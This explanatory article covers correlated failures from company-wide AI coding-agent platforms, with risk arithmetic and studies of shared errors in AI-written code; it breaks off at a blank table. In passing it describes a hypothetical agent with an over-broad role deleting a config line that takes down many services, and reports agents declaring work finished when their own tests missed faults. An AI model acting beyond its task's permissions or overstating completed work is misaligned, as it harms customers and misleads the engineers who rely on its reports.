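# Correlated failures from company-wide AI coding agents with broad internal permissions

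## What is a company-wide coding agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input during the task. A large language model ("the model") makes the decisions. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model tools for actions such as reading files, editing them and running tests. The model picks a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again, until the task looks finished or the harness stops the loop.

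Many programmers run an agent like this on their own computer and watch it work. Since late 2024, some companies have built an agent platform, a shared system that runs coding agents for the whole company. The platform supplies the model, instructions, tools, credentials (keys and passwords that let a program into other systems) and machines the agents run on.

A large internet company divides its software into services, separately deployed pieces such as checkout or login, which call one another over a network. Spotify has nearly 3,000 of them, according to its head of technology, Tyson Singer, in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, published in September 2026. All of them run in production, meaning the live systems that customers use. An agent platform can work on any of these services, whereas an engineer usually looks after a few.

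### One task from start to finish

The first part of Stripe's *Minions*, a pair of articles about the payments company's in-house agents, describes how a request reaches an agent. Suppose customers in Norway see the wrong currency on their receipts. An engineer discussing the problem in Slack, a workplace chat program, tags the Minions app in the thread. The agent receives the whole thread and any links in it. Before the model starts, the platform runs lookup tools on the links that seem relevant, so that the model has the ticket or internal documentation.

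Within about ten seconds, the platform then gives the agent a "devbox", a cloud machine with a recent copy of Stripe's code. As the agent moves through the folders, it reads rule files, which are text files of standing instructions for agents working in a codebase. A rule file might specify which in-house library handles currencies. Stripe attaches nearly all of its rules to particular folders because a long list of universal rules would fill the model's limited working memory before the agent started the task.

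Stripe's harness follows what the company calls a blueprint. Some steps are ordinary code, such as running the style checks or uploading the changes. In others, such as implementing the task or fixing failing tests, the model decides how to proceed. The uploaded changes go to continuous integration, or CI, the automated system that builds and tests each proposed change. CI selects the relevant tests from Stripe's more than three million. Some failures have an automatic fix. The rest go back to the agent, which gets one more attempt and one more CI run. Then a person takes over, whatever the result.

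If the code looks good, the engineer opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for checks and for review by a colleague. Once the colleague approves, someone merges the change, which adds it to the main copy of the code. In a separate step called deployment, the company's release system builds a new version of the receipts service and installs it in production. Many companies use a staged rollout, releasing a change to a few services or users first, and to the rest only if nothing breaks.

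### Three platforms

The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that the company merged over 1,300 pull requests a week containing no human-written code, up from 1,000 in the first part. *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a profile by the software vendor Port, dates the two articles to 9 and 19 February 2026, so the increase took about ten days. The profile gives no later exact count. In *Stripe Minions*, a talk recorded in May, Gray (2026), the engineer who wrote both articles, said only "thousands" a week, which may or may not mean further growth.

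Minions look things up through a tool server called Toolshed, a shared internal service that lets agents query or change other systems. Toolshed uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such requests, and it held nearly 500 tools by mid-February, up from just over 400 in the first article. Stripe's chat bots, agents from outside vendors, and agents that employees assemble without writing code can also use Toolshed. Stripe reports that when an engineer adds a tool, hundreds of different agents can use it immediately. Each agent normally requests only the subset of tools suited to its job.

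Spotify came to agents through an existing practice called Fleet Management, in which an engineer writes one script that edits source code and applies it to thousands of software components. A system called Fleetshift finds the affected components, runs the script on each and opens the pull requests. Fleetshift has produced around half of Spotify's pull requests since mid-2024, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). But scripts handled unusual code badly. The one that updated Java libraries grew to over 20,000 lines as its maintainers added special cases.

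In February 2025 Spotify began replacing the script with Honk, an agent that follows written instructions, and left the rest of the system unchanged. By November 2025 teams had merged more than 1,500 of Honk's pull requests, and by March 2026 it had reached 1,000 every ten days, as reported in InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). That is about 700 a week, roughly half of Stripe's February rate. The weekly count understates Honk's reach because one instruction can produce a pull request for each of many components. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes a Java migration across the company's backend services that took three days. Such work used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months, and now one engineer can run it. A team also used Honk to help move thousands of dataset consumers (programs that read shared data) to new versions of that data.

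InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports the newest Spotify figure, which covers the whole company. Monthly merged changes have more than doubled with AI-assisted development. Honk may not account for most of that increase, since nearly all of Spotify's engineers also use AI tools in their own work.

Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and expense software, gets a larger share of its code from its agent than the other two companies report. The agent, Inspect, writes three of every four pull requests that Ramp merges, according to *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp's merged PRs* by Linear, which makes Ramp's project-tracking software. Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* reports that the share rose from about 30 percent soon after Inspect's launch in November 2025 to about 60 percent in January 2026 and 75 percent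 in May. By July, Inspect had run a million sessions.

Automations now start more of those sessions than people do, according to Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, in *Office Hours*, a recorded conversation with the AI company Anthropic. A schedule or an outside system triggers the agent, which sometimes notifies a person afterwards.

All of these numbers come from the companies themselves or from firms that sell to them. They count merged changes, which can be anything from a one-line correction to a redesign, and they don't measure how often the code later fails.

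### What the services come to share

Before such platforms, two services at one company could have quite separate histories. Different people wrote them, with different habits and different blind spots. Once both services take their changes from one agent platform, they have at least seven things in common:

- The model. Honk runs Claude, Anthropic's model, while Stripe's Minions use models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents.
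- The agent software, meaning the harness and its fixed sequence of steps. Stripe adapted an open-source agent called Goose, and Ramp built Inspect on another, OpenCode. Spotify notes that an improvement to Honk's configuration or tools applies to every pull request it generates, and a mistake in the configuration would travel the same way.
- The rule files. Stripe's engineers also use two commercial coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code, and Stripe arranged for both of them to read the same rules as Minions. A company can therefore run three different agents on one set of instructions.
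- The tools, such as those in Toolshed.
- The credentials. A platform often acts under a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on when it acts. Ramp gives Inspect read-only keys to its data and monitoring systems, and a central team defines what agents may access.
- The tests and the CI system that runs them. Stripe runs around 50,000 builds a week, for people and agents alike.
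- The reviewers. Ramp has a code review bot built on Inspect, so the same software can stand behind both the author of a change and its first critic. Its engineers also review code with OpenAI's Codex, as described in OpenAI's *How Ramp engineers accelerate code review with Codex* (2026).

The machines also belong on the list, though less obviously. Workman (2026) explains in *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* that Ramp's platform prepares a snapshot of each code repository every 30 minutes, with all the outside software libraries installed, and that every new session starts from the latest snapshot. If a faulty library got into a snapshot, every session started from it would contain the fault.

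How much two services share varies a good deal. Stripe sets rules for its agents folder by folder, so an agent working on receipts may never read the rules for fraud detection. Spotify built its harness so that it could swap models, and Ramp lets teams build rival harnesses. Some of the similarity between services also predates the agents. A typical backend service at Spotify already resembled every other one because the company had long insisted on a small set of standard technologies. Spotify's agents do measurably worse in the less uniform parts of the codebase, which gives the company another reason to insist on those standards.

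### Agents that propose and agents that act

Stripe's Minions propose code changes and finish by opening a pull request. They run on devboxes that are isolated from production and real customer data, so their code can harm customers only after it is merged and deployed.

Other agents also act on live systems. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, describes one in *Office Hours*. Cherny asks the agent to run an experiment on a product. It writes the code, and Cherny approves the pull request. The agent then sets itself a reminder, returns the next day to check that the experiment is dividing users evenly, and shows the new version to more people. In Cherny's account, no person is involved in this change to what customers see. A couple of weeks later, the agent may open another pull request to make the winning version permanent.

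Many real arrangements fall between the two. Ramp's On-call Assistant, an agent separate from Inspect, investigates the cause of every incident assigned to the company's engineers and proposes a fix as a pull request, so it responds to live incidents without necessarily changing production. Inspect can query a read-only copy of Ramp's production database, with sensitive contents removed. It also connects to LaunchDarkly, a service for feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a product on or off without a new deployment. An agent that can only read those flags is still a proposer, but one that can set them acts on production even if it can't deploy code.

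Automatic merging also blurs the distinction between proposing a change and making it. Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million maintenance changes through Fleet Management, including those from older scripts, and the vast majority had no human review. When an agent's proposals are merged and deployed this way, only automated checks can stop its mistakes from reaching customers.

### Two ways for many services to fail

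When many services share a platform, they can fail together in two ways. In a repeated fault, the same defect arises separately in many places. In a spreading fault, a defect or mistaken action in one place damages many others. Both produce correlated failures, which occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

An online clothing shop might have a few dozen services and one agent platform. Over a spring, four teams each ask the agent to make their service retry when a request to the bank times out. The agent writes nearly the same code each time, and none of it checks whether the first request went through. All four pull requests pass their tests because no test simulates a slow response from the bank. When the bank responds slowly one Friday, checkout, subscriptions and gift cards charge customers twice, and the refunds service pays them twice. None of these failures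 caused another, and fixing checkout does not fix gift cards. Engineers have to find every copy of the faulty code, including any they have forgotten about.

A wrong sentence in a shared rule file could have led to the same result. The fault would still be a repeated one despite its single origin, because each service would have its own defective code.

Now suppose the same shop asks the agent to tidy the settings of its login service. The agent works under a role that can edit the settings of every service, because one broad role was easier to create than forty narrow ones. It deletes a line that the login code never uses, but every other service reads that line to find the customer database. Within minutes, checkout, search and delivery tracking stop. Nothing is wrong with their code, and they work again once the line is restored.

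Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one fault, mistaken action or stolen credential can damage. In the second case, the agent's role determined the blast radius. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. If the shop had followed it, the agent could not have removed an entry that other services depended on. The rule would not have prevented the double charges, because each copy of the retry code used only the bank access that its service already needed.

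## Why does sharing one agent make large failures likelier?

The clothing shop's double charges came from four copies of the same mistake. Reliability engineers, who study how equipment such as pumps and sensors fails, call this a common-cause failure: two or more items fail because of one shared cause. Rausand's lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Common Cause Failures*, divide the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why other items failed with it. In the shop, the root cause was a missing check in the retry code, and the coupling factor was the agent that wrote all four copies.

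Rausand suggests finding coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, installation staff or procedures. An agent platform introduces something like all four into every service it works on.

Failures with a shared cause can happen far apart in time. In Rausand's example, humidity makes every gas detector in a room likelier to fail, but a long time may pass between one failure and the next. Faulty code can also sit in several services for months, until each service meets the conditions that trigger it.

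### One hundred services

The beta-factor model is the most common way to quantify this. It splits an item's failures into those whose cause affects only that item and those whose cause affects every item at once. β (beta) is the second group's share of the total.

Suppose a company has 100 services, and each receives one change in a round of updates. Each change has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty change makes its service fail. On average, one service fails per round. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more services fail in the same round is about 8 in 100 million.

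If β is 0.1, a tenth of each service's 1% chance of failure comes from a shared cause. In any round, there is a 0.1% chance that all 100 services fail together, and each service also has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own. The average is still one failure per round, because the shared cause contributes 0.1 and the separate faults contribute 0.9. But a failure of ten or more services is about 13,000 times more likely than if all failures were independent. If an engineer finds one broken service, there is a 10% chance that the other 99 are broken too.

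Correlated failures can produce a much larger expected loss even when the average number of failures stays at one. Suppose loss grows with the square of the number of failed services, so that one failure causes a loss of 1 unit, ten cause 100 and a hundred cause 10,000. With independent faults, the expected loss per round is about 2 units. With β at 0.1, the shared cause adds 0.1% of 10,000, or 10 units, and the separate faults bring the total to 11.7. If every fault hits all the services, the expected loss is 1% of 10,000, or 100 units.

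The company would have trouble noticing the difference from its own record. At one round a week, it would wait about 19 years on average for all 100 services to fail together, so several years without such a failure are only weak evidence that β is zero. The riskiest arrangement would usually look the most reliable, because if every fault hit all the services, 99 rounds in 100 would pass without any failure, compared with 37 in 100 under independence.

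The value 0.1 is not an estimate for coding agents. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, includes a checklist of about 40 questions for setting β. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 10% depending on the component, but they apply to hardware such as sensors and controllers. A realistic figure for agents would have to come from experiments on AI-written code.

Rausand points out that the model is also crude, because it assumes a fault hits either one item or all of them. A mistake in one of Stripe's folder-level rule files might affect a dozen services but not the rest. Suppose the shared cause in the example occurs twice as often but hits only a random half of the services. The average number of failures stays the same, but the expected loss falls from 11.7 units to about 6.8. More detailed models give each possible number of simultaneous failures its own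 probability, but they need far more data on past failures, and simultaneous failures are rare.

Besides squaring the number of failures, another way to give large failures extra weight is to average only the worst 5% of outcomes, as Nagaraj and Lee (2026) do in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their example, many agents run on one model. Each agent's own faults cause 0.15 units of harm on average. In 3% of cases, a shock to the shared model adds one unit of harm per agent. The overall average is then 0.18 units per agent, but the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.75, because most of those cases include the shock.

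Without the shared shock, the agents' separate faults would average out as their number grew, until even the worst cases were close to typical. The shock keeps the figure near 0.75 however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration, but their general result, that adding agents does not dilute a shared shock, doesn't depend on them.

### Does loss really grow faster than the count?

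If ten failures cause exactly ten times the loss of one, the expected loss in the 100-service example is one unit whatever β is. The company's failures would come in clumps, but it would lose no more in the long run. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether loss grows faster than the number of failures, and there are several reasons why it might.

When one service fails, another can often take its place. If a shop's recommendations fail, it can show bestsellers instead, as long as the bestseller list still works. If part of the damage comes from pairs of services that could have replaced each other but both fail, that part grows roughly with the square of the number of failed services. Ten failed services form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

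A backup also fails if it has the same fault. Say the shop keeps a backup payment service, and each service has a 1% chance of a fault per round. If the faults are independent, both services fail in one round out of 10,000. With β at 0.1, both fail in about one round out of 900. Using a different model for the backup may help less than the shop expects. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents that vote on decisions, argues that even different models can fail together when they judge the same evidence.

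When many services fail together, total downtime can grow faster than the number of failures because services have to wait for repair. Suppose one team can fix one service an hour. If ten services fail, the first is down for one hour and the last for ten, for a total of 55 service-hours. If a hundred fail, the total is 5,050 service-hours, about 92 times as many. Extra teams would shorten the queue, but a company rarely has enough spare engineers to repair everything at once. Engineers who normally rely on the agent for repairs may also have to work without it while they find out whether it caused the problem.

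Loss can also grow more slowly than the number of failed services. Once checkout is down, the shop loses little more when gift cards fail as well. In the extreme case, any single failure stops the whole business, so only the chance of at least one failure matters. That chance is 63% per round with independent faults, 60% with β at 0.1, and 1% when every fault hits all the services, so such a business would be much better off if its services failed together.

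Most large companies probably fall in between. Their losses would rise steeply while some services can still stand in for others, and level off once customers can't buy anything. The square is a reasonable guess for the steep part, but a company should check it against its own outages before relying on it.

### A simple account of loss

For a rough estimate of what shared faults cost in a year, a company can multiply four quantities:

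**shared faults per year × services reached × hours until undone × loss per service-hour**

Google's reliability engineers use a similar formula for ordinary outages. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown multiplies the time needed to detect and repair a failure by its yearly frequency and by the share of users affected. The formula above adds a price and counts services instead of users, because a shared agent changes services.

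Suppose the clothing shop has 40 services and two shared faults a year. On average, each fault takes down 20 services for four hours, and each hour of downtime for one service costs $1,000. The expected loss is 2 × 20 × 4 × $1,000, or $160,000 a year.

The hours are counted from the start of the damage, which may be well before anyone notices. *Are your SLOs realistic* (Sachto, 2022), also from Google, gives the example of an alarm that reads from a log. If entries take five minutes to reach the log, every detection takes five minutes longer.

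The $160,000 figure assumes, among other things, that a service-hour costs the same no matter which service is down or how many others are down with it. This leaves out the steep growth in loss, although the shop could account for it by using a higher price for larger failures.

The formula also multiplies averages, which works only if wide faults take no longer to undo than narrow ones. Suppose one of the shop's two faults reached 2 services for one hour, and the other reached 38 services for seven hours. The averages are still 20 services and four hours, but the total is 268 service-hours instead of the 160 the formula gives, and the loss is $268,000.

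The average number of hours is hard to estimate. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for spotting trends. Brown recommends aiming for estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. At that precision, a company can use the formula to help choose which risk to tackle first, but not to justify a precise budget.

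Finally, the formula assumes that someone can undo the fault. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, there is no number of hours to enter. Nagaraj and Lee treat such losses separately. In their basic model, only preventing the action or exposing fewer agents to the shared shock reduces the loss, because reviewing the action afterwards comes too late.

### How much better would a shared agent have to be?

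Every comparison in the 100-service example kept the chance of a fault at 1%. Rausand criticises the beta-factor model for a similar assumption. The model treats β as the share of a fixed total of failures that have a common cause, so when an engineer protects a plant against common causes, independent failures appear to become more frequent. A company that adopts an agent platform could easily change both the chance of a fault and the share of faults with a common cause. The agent might make fewer mistakes than the teams it replaces, particularly if a lesson learned in one service goes into a rule file that covers them all.

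The table shows how far the fault rate would have to fall to offset the effect of the correlation, again assuming 100 services and a loss that grows with the square of the number that fail.

| β | Expected loss at a 1% fault rate | Fault rate that brings the loss back to 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.74% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 0.32% |
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02% |

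If β were 0.1, the agent would have to produce fewer than a fifth as many faulty changes as the teams did. If all of its faults were shared, it would have to produce only a fiftieth as many.

The fault rate doesn't have to fall nearly as far if loss grows less steeply with the number of failures. Suppose ten failures cause about 32 times the loss of one, instead of 100 times (a power of 1.5 instead of 2). With β at 0.1, the fault rate then has to fall only to about 0.65%. If loss is proportional to the number of failures, any reduction in the fault rate leaves the company better off.

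Comparing the agent with fully independent teams somewhat overstates the risk it adds. Engineers at one company already share libraries, tests and habits, so their faults were never independent. If β was 0.05 before the platform arrived and 0.1 afterwards, a fall in the fault rate from 1% to 0.6% would be enough, even with the steeper loss.

A shared agent may also speed up repairs, since one corrected instruction can produce a fix for every service. Faster repair alone can't easily offset the added loss. With β at 0.1 and an unchanged fault rate, the company would have to undo shared failures about 35 times faster to bring the expected loss back to 2 units, assuming that loss is proportional to the length of the outage. Combining faster repair with fewer faults looks more achievable. If the agent halves the fault rate and the company undoes shared failures in a quarter of the time, the expected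 loss is about 1.9 units, slightly lower than under independence.

Spotify's Java migration took only three days, but an outage that stops customers from paying has to be fixed much faster. Engineers could speed up an urgent fix by skipping the staged rollout, but a rushed fix to 100 services could easily introduce another shared fault. Sachto advises against changing everything at once.

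## Do AI-written programs fail in the same places?

No experiment has measured β (the share of failures with a common cause) for coding agents, but several have measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

Engineers asked this question long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. A simpler arrangement, with two programs that had to agree, controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Such schemes rely on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

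Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

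Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared failures came from the same omission in a geometric argument. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

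About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered several possible reasons, including that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove one-off faults and leave the common ones. If testing does this, a company's CI system would reduce the number of faults that reach production but increase the proportion of them shared by multiple programs.

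### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 setups, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million further tests, a much larger share than among the students' programs.

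Two or more agent-written programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Nearly all of this overlap seems to come from one mistake. Part of the specification concerns the smallest circle that contains three points, and many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Ron and colleagues counted 419 shared failures within each of the three languages, Python, Rust and Pascal, so these were probably failures on the same 419 inputs.

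Pairs of faulty programs from different agent products failed on exactly the same inputs slightly less often than pairs from the same product (55% versus 65%). The circle mistake was common, but none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A company that used Codex for this task would have avoided the mistake, while a company that used another agent might have had many copies of it.

The size of the excess depends heavily on which programs are compared. It was 155-fold among the Pascal programs alone but fourfold in the full set, where a single program with over 10,000 failures accounts for most of the expected overlap and so makes the excess look small. The difference between fourfold for agents and tenfold for students therefore doesn't show that agents fail together less.

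### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both of those experiments used one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, under three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination gave up to 900 programs per problem.

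The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% were fully correct. The evidence on shared failures comes from the remaining 19%, which passed the basic tests but failed others. Programs like these are the most worrying for companies because they look fine at first.

For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number they would both fail by chance. If the programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independence predicts:

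**expected shared failures = FᵢFⱼ / T**

Suppose two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests. The second program fails a fifth of all tests, so if the failures are independent, it should also fail about a fifth of the 6 tests that the first one fails, or 1.2 tests. If the programs share 5 failures, the excess is 3.8.

To judge whether an excess is surprising, the researchers divided it by its standard deviation under independence, the square root of:

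**FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))**

In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.89, so the score is 3.8 / 0.89, or about 4.3. A score of zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and scores above about 2 rarely arise by chance.

The average score across all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 65.9% of pairs deviated significantly from independence. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs that deviated significantly rose to 71.8%.

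The rise from 2.04 to 3.39 overstates how much more the programs fail together on edge cases. The score equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), so it grows with the number of tests, T. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, so the two average scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a modest difference. (In the example with 30 tests, the correlation is 0.79.)

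The choice of model mattered most. Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than pairs from different models, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Prompt style made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for something unconventional, so a company is unlikely to get independent failures by telling its agent to be creative.

Programs that fail tests in different ways can also share a cause. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. The 34 faulty programs for one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, failed in 16 different patterns. Yet most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were laid out. In a company, a fault like this could look like unrelated bugs in a dozen services.

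The scoring method can also err in the other direction, because it treats all tests within a group as equally hard. If some inputs are hard for everyone, even unrelated programs will tend to fail on them together, and the score will count this as correlation. Knight and Leveson argued that the reason programs fail together doesn't matter for a system in operation, but it does matter to a company deciding whether to adopt a shared agent, because separate human teams would have struggled with the hard inputs too. Nogueira and colleagues did not score faulty human programs on the same problems, so their results can't show how much correlation the AI adds.

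### How much voting recovers

Majority voting gives a practical measure of how much overlapping failures limit the benefit of combining programs. Nogueira and colleagues grouped programs written for the same problem and counted a group as correct if most of its members passed each test. The members that passed could differ from test to test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

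They then divided this gain by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The ratio was 0.44 for groups of five programs, which implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95. The ratio fell to 0.24 when all five programs came from one model.

Groups from one model were more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 against 0.91 for mixed groups, but this is a side effect of the initial filter. More of a strong model's programs pass the basic tests, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of programs that pass. If 20 programs from a strong model and 10 from a weak one pass, the strong model's programs can form 15,504 different groups of five and the weak model's only 252. Strong models therefore dominate the average for one-model groups, while mixed groups include more programs from weak models.

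GPT-OSS, the strongest model in the study, had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, while the best pairing of two models reached 0.97. Starting with a better model can improve reliability more than adding variety. But voting did help in the missile experiment by Ron and colleagues, where groups of three cut average failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

Few companies run three versions of a service and use the majority result, but overlapping failures also make a backup service less reliable if the same model wrote both the backup and the original.

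### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. Weaker models shared simple errors that the stronger ones avoided. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the opposite: the more accurate two models are, the more their errors agree.

Kim and colleagues analysed two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Some unrelated models also agreed almost completely, such as one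 from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

The two papers' findings are compatible because the papers measure different things. If two models each got 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 10 of those questions were the same, the overlap would be what chance alone would produce, so the score used by Nogueira and colleagues would be zero. If the models also chose the same wrong answer on all 10, the measure used by Kim and colleagues would be 100%. Strong models may therefore fail on fewer of the same questions and still give more similar answers when both fail.

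The papers' findings may also differ because a contest program can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer. But the papers agree that shared origins make errors more alike, which matters more than their differences to a company with one agent platform. In the contest study, even the strongest models repeated their own failures from one attempt to the next.

### What happens to the choices people leave open

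The experiments so far gave every model the same complete specification. In practice, people specify some things and leave the rest to the AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined how this affected 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026.

Burtch measured how similar the programs were in two ways. The first compared their literal text, such as variable names and commands. The second used an AI model trained to represent programs similarly when they do similar things, however they are written. After ChatGPT's release, the text of programs in the same contest became more alike, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar their approaches were.

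The clearest case is the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce a result. Programmers already liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among the programs that set a seed, the share that used 42 rose from about 42% around the time of ChatGPT's release to 92% by May 2026. The text of the code also became more similar in data loading, plotting and variable names, but not in the commands that call machine-learning algorithms.

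Burtch's explanation is that contestants still make the decisions they care about, such as the choice of algorithm, so those stay varied. They leave the rest to the AI, and those decisions converge on the model's defaults.

An unattended coding agent has many more decisions to make. An engineer at Stripe can start a task from a chat thread, and automations start most of the sessions at Ramp. In both cases, there may be no one choosing how the code should work. Burtch expects approaches to converge in such settings, because a developer who only wants a bug fixed may not specify how. The Kaggle data can't confirm this, because contestants have a strong reason to differ from their rivals, whereas a company's engineers usually want their code to look like everyone else's.

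The double charges at the clothing shop would fit this pattern if none of the four teams asked for the missing check and the agent left it out each time.

Similarity, such as many programs using the number 42, isn't harmful in itself. But contests with more similar programs also had larger score drops when scoring moved from the public leaderboard, which contestants can see while they work, to the private one. This is only an association, but it is what one would expect if similar programs had relied on the same quirks in the visible data.

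### Which mistakes recur

It is easy to leave security requirements out of a prompt. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models wrote the same automation tools from identical prompts. Every email-sending program was vulnerable to template injection, in which an attacker's text can run as instructions. Every program that watched folders for new files could be made to access folders it shouldn't. Only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one model.

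Asking for secure code may not help much. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in AI-written programs, an explicit security instruction improved results by only 4 percentage points on average. The instruction had no measurable effect on tasks that involved allocating memory, probably because most C code on the internet lacks the relevant check and the models learned to leave it out.

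*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the largest study of coding errors by type, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs in four languages. A few kinds of error accounted for most of the failures, but the mix varied by model. Forgetting to include a library caused 93% of the compilation errors that Gemini 2.0 Flash made in C++, but only one of the 102 that GPT-OSS made. Switching models would change which fault a company's services share, even if it did not reduce the number of faults.

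Compilation errors rarely matter in production because CI catches them immediately. Numeric overflow, in which a result is too large for the space reserved for it, is more dangerous. It caused 44% of the crashes in Rust and about 5% or less in each of C, C++ and Java, largely because Rust, in the mode used for testing, stops the program on overflow. In the other three languages, the program usually continues with a wrong number. If an agent makes this mistake in services written in several languages, the Rust service may crash during testing while the others pass.

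### Agents in real codebases

Unlike company code, contest problems are short and each has a single correct behaviour. The models in the two contest studies also could not run and correct their first attempts before the researchers counted the errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues argue that programs are most likely to fail independently in contests, because real specifications are vaguer and leave more room for shared misunderstandings. That seems plausible, but a real agent can also run tests and fix its work. The models they studied, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

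Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten more recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on code from 140 open-source projects. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the projects' histories. The agent worked on each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left after the previous request, and could run its own tests. Hidden tests then checked the result, but the agent never saw whether its code passed.

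Agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains, and they tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten failed on 16% of the chains, or about 45, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If failures were independent, Cuadron and Gupta would have expected fewer than one chain in each group. Stronger agents completed more requests, but they did not succeed on a different set. Therefore, if an agent's change fails because the request is hard, a weaker agent is unlikely to do better.

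As with the contest scores, the failures overlap partly because some requests are harder than others. Two agents can also fail on the same request for different reasons, and the completion figures don't show whether they made the same mistake.

An unnoticed mistake in a chain also made later ones more likely. Agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a fault. The next request failed about twice as often as it would have on sound code. When agents were told from outside that their work had failed and got one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

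*CrossSWE* (2026) tested five models on work that spans several codebases. It reports that the most common failure for all five was leaving the codebases inconsistent with each other, for example by changing how one program sends data without changing how another reads it. This accounted for 44% of the GPT model's failures and 29% of DeepSeek's. The result doesn't show whether the models make this mistake in the same places, but services at a large company exchange data constantly, so a shared weakness of this type could affect many of them.

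### Does a model catch its own mistakes?

Ramp's code review bot runs on the same software as the agent that writes most of the company's code. If a model tends to miss the same faults it makes, this kind of review gives less protection than it appears to.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 contest problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, and submitted a final version.

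| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
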